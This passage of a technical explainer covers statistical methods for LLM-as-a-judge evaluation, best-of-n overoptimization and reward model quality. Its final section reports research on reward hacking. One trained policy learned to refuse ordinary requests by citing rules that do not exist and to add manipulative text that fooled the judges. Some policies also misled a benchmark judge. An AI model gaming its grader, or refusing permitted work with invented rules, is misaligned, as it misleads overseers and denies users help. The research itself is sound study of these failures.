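*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even the original PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ is at least as precise as the original, and for pass/fail verdicts it reaches the lowest variance possible from this kind of data. In the paper's simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

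They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. They used three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. In each of 1,000 trials per setting, the researchers revealed a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 labels, and computed 90% intervals for Claude's win rate. A sound method's intervals should contain the true rate in about 90% of trials.

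| Method | How often the interval contained the true rate | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw win rate | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the pairing and judge | Not meaningful |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

The raw win rate did well only where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate because they covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. PPI++ was clearly the best of the corrections, but the table does not compare its intervals with those from human votes alone. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes without a judge would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide. These judges therefore appear to have saved no human labeling.

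PPI++ has a stricter requirement than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Its labeled outputs must be a random sample from the system being evaluated, on the same kind of prompts. Suppose the labels come from an old system that was right 50% of the time, and the example judge passed 60% of its answers, which is 10 points too high. A new system is right 20% of the time, and the judge passes 42% of its answers. Subtracting the old 10 points, as the original version of the method does, gives 32%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct rate, (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 20%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the labeled set and the test set had different shares of right answers.

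Someone with fresh labels for the system being evaluated should therefore use PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction is for labels that come from elsewhere, and it works only if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on the new outputs as on the labeled ones.

### Comparing two systems

That condition is most likely to fail when an evaluator compares systems. The system that is right 60% of the time has a pass rate of 66%. Suppose a rival is equally accurate, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity on them is only 0.5. The rival's pass rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Correcting this figure with the first system's error rates gives (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 73%. The correction makes two equally accurate systems appear 13 points apart, when their raw pass rates differed by 8 points.

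Correcting both systems with the same error rates always divides the raw gap by J. This is right if the judge treats both systems alike, because its mistakes then blur real differences. If the gap comes from the judge's unequal treatment, dividing by J magnifies the error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the resulting bias in the large-sample case. If system A has accuracy θ, and the evaluator corrects it with error rates from system B, A's figure will be off by

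[θ × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − θ) × (A's specificity − B's)] / B's J

where "A's sensitivity" means the judge's sensitivity on A's outputs. For the example, this is −0.4 × (0.5 − 0.7) / 0.6, or 13 points.

A judge's error rates can differ sharply between systems even when the systems don't differ in style. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80 out of 100. System A is right on those 80 and five more, while System B is right on those 80 and 15 more. The judge agrees with A on 95 questions, because they share 15 mistakes, and with B on only 85, so the better system gets the lower score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers when every system is right wherever the judge is right. In a more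 realistic test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for the ten top-scoring models. This badly scrambled the ranking but did not fully reverse it.

Fiedler tested the corrections on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a harder set of such questions. A judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key served as the human labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest as the test. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

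| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, with as many labels as the shared correction | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

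In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The raw pass rates already wrongly favored Qwen, and the correction more than doubled the error. This happened mainly because the judge, Mistral Large, differed in sensitivity between the two models. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which left a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting Gemma's 69.9% pass rate with Qwen's error rates gives an accuracy of about 24%, when the true figure was 76.6%. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction again wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, this time by 21.8 points.

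Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. With such a low J, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled questions, so that third of the questions probably happened to favor Gemma 3. Switching to the other judge gave almost the same estimate, +13.7, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates used the same labeled questions.

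Fiedler recommends checking the difference in J between the two systems before using the same correction for both. In biology the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which is a clear warning. In math it was −0.12 and the interval just included zero, but the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen where there was practically none. A difference in J that is too small to detect can therefore still distort the comparison, particularly when the systems are close. J also stays the same if the judge gains as much sensitivity as it loses in specificity on the second system, so the two rates need to be checked separately.

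A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw pass rates put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, and the true lead was 2.6. The judge had greatly overstated both models' accuracy, but by about the same amount, so the errors cancelled. They might not cancel for another pair of models.

### How many human labels a judge can save

With unlimited judged outputs, the most that each human label can be worth is

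1 / (1 − ρ²) labels

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the same outputs. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this figure and that PPI++ attains it. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, ρ² is 0.385, so each label is worth 1.63 and 200 labels do the work of about 325. Running the judge on millions more outputs would not raise that number.

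Their main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. The judge can then at most double the value of each human label, which saves at most half of the human labeling.

An example shows why. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 90 of the 100. The judge's mistakes are then as common as the failures the evaluator is trying to count, and people have to find both. In the most helpful case, the judge fails all ten wrong answers and, by mistake, ten right ones. Everything it passes is right, so the only uncertainty is in the 20 answers it failed, half of which are right. The variance per label is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for human labels alone, so each label is as informative as 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels used without the judge.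 If the judge instead passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones, each label is as informative as only 1.25.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for several judges on MMLU and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. It stayed below the limit of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the multiplier somewhat, but it still did not exceed two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the proof of the limit does not depend on them.

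The proof assumes that the human labels are a random sample, that the method is unbiased and treats all outputs alike, and that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. The last assumption is the easiest to avoid, because checking an answer against a reliable reference is often easier than producing it, and many evaluations concern small models that a leading model can grade well. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The assumption is most likely to hold where evaluators most want help, in grading a new model that may be better than every available judge.

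Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of labels needed by relaxing the remaining assumptions. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. They estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allow only error rates within a plausible range taken from the labeled data. This rules out extreme values that a small sample can produce by chance, but introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside the range. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. When the researchers also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group, the reduction was up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and it was largest when labels were few. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number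 of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. Dorner and colleagues also tried dividing outputs into groups, but when the judge was no better than the model it graded, this rarely did more than double the value of each label.

Another approach uses the results so far to choose what people label next, instead of drawing a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies this to leaderboards, where a program decides which pair of systems people should compare next. With a good judge, the program needs fewer human comparisons to reach the same precision. But the paper also proves that the program must keep collecting human comparisons for the ranking to be reliable, since even a very accurate judge can't reproduce each person's preferences. These results reduce the number of human labels needed, but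 they don't overturn the conclusion that evaluating frontier models still takes the same order of magnitude of human labels as it would without a judge.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a corrected score without knowing how the evaluator corrected it. The table shows what a report on the worked PPI++ example might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, settings and date |
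| Raw result | Judge passed 66% of 1,000 answers |
| Human labels | 200 answers from this system, drawn at random |
| Sensitivity on this system | 90% (114 of 126 right answers; interval 84% to 94%) |
| Specificity on this system | 68% (50 of 74 wrong answers; interval 56% to 77%) |
| Youden's J | 0.58 |
| Corrected accuracy | 61.5% by PPI++ (interval 56% to 67%) |

The judge's version and prompt belong in the report because the error rates apply only to that combination. If the provider updates the model or the evaluator rewords the prompt, the evaluator must measure the error rates again by running the new judge on the labeled answers. The evaluator can reuse the human labels because the answers haven't changed.

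A comparison needs these figures for each system, the difference in each error rate, and an interval for the gap between the systems. When both systems answered the same prompts, the evaluator should compute that interval by resampling prompts and keeping the two answers to each prompt together. Otherwise the interval won't account for both systems' tendency to do badly on the same hard questions. The report should also state which sources of uncertainty the interval covers, since an interval based only on the unlabeled outputs leaves out the uncertainty in the error rates.

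If J is low, or the judge treats the two systems differently, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favorable result. For the biology questions, the defensible conclusion would have been that this judge's results did not show which model was better.

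## Choosing the best of several outputs by score

A high score is weaker evidence of quality when someone picked the answer because of that score. In best-of-n selection, the user keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. That answer may have scored highest because it is good or because the grader overrated it, and often both contribute. Its score therefore tends to overstate its quality, even if the grader's errors average zero over all the answers.

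### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 4 could have a quality of 4 and no error, or a quality of 2 and an error of 2. The second combination is about 55 times as likely, because one very large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones. On average, an answer that scores 4 has a quality of 2.

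Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent, normal and average zero,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error variance were three times the quality variance, expected quality would be a quarter of the score. The rule applies to every answer, but it matters most after selection, because the selected answers have high scores and therefore large expected errors.

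The table shows the averages for three graders. The noisy grader is the one just described, with equal variances. The perfect grader makes no errors. The faulty grader measures quality exactly, except that it adds a huge random amount to the score of one answer in 100, regardless of the answer's quality.

| Answers drawn | Winner's score, noisy grader | Winner's quality, noisy grader | Winner's quality, perfect grader | Winner's quality, faulty grader |
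|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The noisy grader is still useful. Using it to choose from 100 answers gives the same quality as using a perfect grader to choose from 16. But the gap between the winning answer's score and its quality grows with the number of answers, from 0.73 with four to 2.29 with 1,000.

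In an ordinary test, the faulty grader puts about 99% of pairs in the right order, compared with 75% for the noisy grader. When it chooses among four answers, the fault affects at least one of them only 4% of the time, but with 100 answers this rises to 63%. The grader then picks the answer with the largest fault, which is only average because the fault is unrelated to quality. With 1,000 answers, the gain from selection disappears.

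The difference lies in the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens as n grows when quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it:

- With normal errors, each extra point of error is harder to come by than the last. High quality therefore remains the easier way to reach an extreme score, and selection keeps improving towards the best possible quality.
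- With Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and longer tails, each extra point is rarer by the same factor. High quality then gives a fixed advantage, and the gain levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100. A slightly better answer has practically no advantage at extreme scores, so the winner's expected quality falls back to the average.

Selection can do even worse if the grader's errors depend on quality. If a grader scores good answers consistently but bad answers erratically, the highest scores eventually come from bad answers as the number of outputs grows, and picking at random would be better. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, one grader ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet its choices got worse once the number of outputs passed a certain point.

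### Agreement across prompts and choices within them

Even when scores have no extreme errors, a grader that agrees well with a reference overall may be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. The measure of success was recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge's choices captured:

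recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average of random picks)

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg treats them as a stand-in for true quality.

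A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have quality 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have quality 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores the first two 90 and the other two 30. Its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with quality, yet they don't help anyone choose between the answers to either prompt. In the real data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores fell to 0.27.

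This within-prompt correlation is the figure that matters for selection. In the normal model above, recovery equals it exactly. The noisy grader's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and with 16 answers it achieves 1.25 of a possible 1.77, or 71%. Landesberg's tests of five other judges on about 500 prompts come close to this rule:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
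|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A weak judge can look accurate if some of the test answers are easy to tell apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the original four answers apart. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on answers that are as similar to each other as the ones it will have to choose between.

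### Ties, and when comparing answers directly helps

GPT-5 did poorly partly because it used only about 20 different scores. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time, so the choice between them was random. When the scores differed, the better answer had the higher score 67.6% of the time.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of these pairs and recovered 21.1% of the possible gain, while direct comparisons tied on 3.9% and recovered 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference favored one answer. The direct comparison chose a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could detect many differences that did not show up in its scores. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes recovery look higher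 than it would be on similar answers alone.

The evidence that direct comparison helps is less clear with four answers. In one analysis, where most prompts had only some of the six possible comparisons, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. In another, with all six comparisons for every prompt, it fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The second analysis used only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was also 79.8% in this analysis but 21.0% on 5,000 prompts, so these samples are too small to show whether direct comparison helps.

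Breaking ties does not by itself make the choices much more accurate. For 500 prompts, Landesberg scored each answer five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure carefully how quality changes as selection or training pushes a grader's score higher. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then chose or trained answers to score well on a proxy and checked the gold scores. The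 gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure optimization pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a new policy π has moved from the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. If the policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and KL is zero. If the new policy doubles the probability of half the original answers and never produces the rest, KL is log 2, or 0.69.

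Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, but it does change how likely a user is to receive each answer. Rank the original policy's answers by score, and let u be the share that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to reach the user as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers gives

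KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

as long as scores never tie. The formula grows slowly. Drawing 16 answers gives a KL of 1.8, and drawing 60,000 gives only 10.

With d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score, measured relative to the original policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how much the proxy's failures reduce it later. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

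For best-of-n, the curve peaks where d = α/(2β), at a gold score of α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers:

| Answers drawn | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Here 16 answers give 79% of the largest possible gain, and going from 100 to 1,400 adds little. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, with a KL of 20 and a gold score of 1.8. A developer would have to estimate the real coefficients from outputs whose quality is known.

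Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to raise the proxy score by the same amount, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A given KL therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

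Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors quality would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the fall was gentler. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, though both peaked at almost the same KL.

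One of the paper's examples shows the limits of treating a reward model's scores as the truth. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which is right and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model also makes errors, so the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model. It doesn't measure any failings that the gold model shares with its human labelers.

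### How much more preference data helps

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

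They also prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the qualities of answers are independent and normal. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt,

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, and there is a limit to how far the best of that many answers can be above average. Once KL exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimization can't raise the limit. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%.

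The experiments support slow growth better than this exact formula. For the smallest proxy choosing the best of n, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The researchers increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result may not apply to a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

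### Checking the highest-scoring answers

Ordinary accuracy tests give equal weight to all of a grader's scores, but best-of-n depends mostly on the highest ones. With 64 answers, there is a 47% chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution. Gui and colleagues therefore look at how true quality changes with an answer's rank. Write Q(u) for the average quality of answers that score above a share u of the others. The expected quality of the best of n is

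V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the formula puts more of its weight near u = 1. They prove that if quality Q never falls as rank u rises, drawing more answers never lowers V(n), the expected quality of the winner. So if V(n) falls as n grows, Q must fall over some range of rising ranks.

Their warning statistic is the average quality of the top-scoring answers minus the average quality of all answers. Suppose a model writes 32 programs for each of several hundred tasks, and 60% of the programs work. If the rate is only 52% among programs that scored in the top four for their task, the statistic is −8 percentage points, and the developer should choose from fewer than 32 programs. Computing the statistic requires knowing which programs work. The spread of the top scores alone predicted failures worse than chance.

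Gui and colleagues applied the statistic to 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. It was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three other models did worse than random selection even when choosing between two programs. With one of them, InternLM2-7B, the highest-scored of 32 programs was 17.1 percentage points less likely to be correct than a random one.

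The researchers then computed the statistic on half of each dataset. Where it was negative, they used the same half to set a limit on n and tested that limit on the other half. On the six combinations with negative values, the limits raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points over always choosing from 32 answers. The statistic predicted where a limit would help with an AUC of 0.983 (the chance that it rated a randomly chosen case where a limit helped as riskier than one where it didn't). Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could easily be chance because a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests. The advantage of the new statistic is that the same data can also be used to estimate how many answers are safe to draw.

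Changing the grader's input can create the problem. When the Tulu 3 reward model was given both question and answer, it did best choosing from 64 answers to competition math problems. When it was given only the answer, it did best with four, and correctness was 6.0 points lower with 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder removed most of the drop, so the missing question can't be the only cause, and the changed chat format probably contributed. A good result also holds only up to the number of answers tested, because a rare fault that doesn't appear among 32 answers can still determine which one is chosen from 1,000.

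### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

Few developers run such checks on every available reward model, so many start from a benchmark. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of the six categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, and whether an answer stays on topic. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer over another.

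| Grader | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factual accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B version built on Llama 3.1) | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 76.5 |

These were among the best results in 2025, and newer graders may do better. Some large differences don't show up in the average. Gemini scored 12 points higher than the top reward model in mathematics, so a developer selecting math answers should compare graders by their math scores.

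The benchmark's correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results is plausible, since both tasks require picking the best of several answers to one prompt. But the reward models varied widely in quality, so the correlation is weaker evidence about which of two good models would choose better. The benchmark's answers are also easier to tell apart than several attempts by one model. In Landesberg's test on 300 of the benchmark's prompts, recovery was 86.7%.

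The scores were a poorer guide to training, partly because some top-scoring reward models had different origins from the policy. In Malik and colleagues' tests, decent reward models that shared the policy's origins raised its average on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60. Training also worked less well when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training method to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

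*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers a further reason why accuracy doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in the right order. Best-of-n picks the best answer, because only the order matters. Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the differences, and these are so small that the policy hardly changes. The paper proves that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as

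1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

where the variance is that of the scores for the policy's own answers to a prompt. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Some training algorithms divide each reward by the spread of rewards for the same prompt, which may offset part of the effect.

The researchers tested this by training a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. Five ordinary reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together so that their variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts,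 an ordinary reward model worked better than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the ordinary models and sometimes fell.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a reward model may give one policy's typical answers clearly different scores and another's nearly equal ones. This could explain part of the effect of model origins Malik and colleagues observed. When the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. High variance was not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the highest variance, produced the largest increase in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in true reward.

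## Training a model on a grader's scores

Best-of-n selection can only choose among answers that a model already writes. If the model produces a certain odd answer once in a million attempts, a user who draws 16 answers will almost never see it, however highly the grader would score it. Training removes this protection because once the model happens to write the odd answer, the high score makes similar answers more common. Later rounds of training can reinforce them until the model usually gives the odd answer.

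Suppose the model being trained writes eight answers to a prompt, and the grader gives seven of them a 5 and one a 9. The scores average 5.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the scaling used in the judge training described earlier gives the answer that scored 9 a push of +2.6 and each of the others a push of −0.4. The push is the same whether the top-scoring answer was excellent or exploited a mistake in the grader.

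Training can raise a grader's score without a matching rise in the quality the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Because the score goes up whether or not quality does, researchers check for reward hacking with a reference judge. This is a stronger grader or panel of graders that isn't used to train the model and whose judgments are treated as correct.

### Policies that won over the reference judge

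Liu and colleagues first trained small judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's scores, then used those judges to train policies. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, much as Gao and colleagues had used their gold model. The policies started from three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) and trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had not seen. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge both scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

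When the training judge scored outputs without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned its top score of 9. The reference judge's scores rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger training judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

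Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters again earned nearly top scores from those judges, but this time the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Normally, one would conclude from such curves that the policies had really improved.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing rules that did not exist, and to add text vouching for the refusal. It did this in all 100 or so answers the researchers read. The judges already had instructions to give manipulative text very low marks, and gpt-oss-120b still rewarded this pattern after the researchers added rules aimed at it.

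The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, a different judge and a different format, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and a little below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On hard prompts, mostly about software and math, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with answers that misled the judge. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

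Neither policy had trained against GPT-4.1, so using different judges for training and benchmarking doesn't rule out reward hacking. The trick does not always carry over, though. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model accounts for the difference.

### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues had measured how closely each judge's marks agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b. A developer choosing a judge would naturally look at this figure. It turned out to be a poor guide:

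| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the reference judge's analyses | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the reference judge's analyses | 89.3 | Kept rising |
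| 4B, reasoning, learned from the marks alone | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the marks alone | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |

Policies exploited all the judges that did not reason, including the one with the highest agreement in the table, 89.7. The 4B judge with 85.9 produced the opposite curve, while an 8B judge with 86.0 did not. One reason agreement did not predict these results is that the agreement test used ordinary answers from a mixture of language models, with few or no answers of the kind the policies later learned to write. A judge's errors on that kind of answer decided how training turned out.

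The last two judges also reasoned before giving a mark, so reasoning alone did not make the difference either. The judges that produced rising curves had learned to imitate the reference judge's written analyses as well as its marks. Longer analyses also gave better results. When the analyses were shortened to an average of 43 tokens, the policies hacked the reward badly. At 200 tokens the results were better, but on average still worse than at nearly 1,000.

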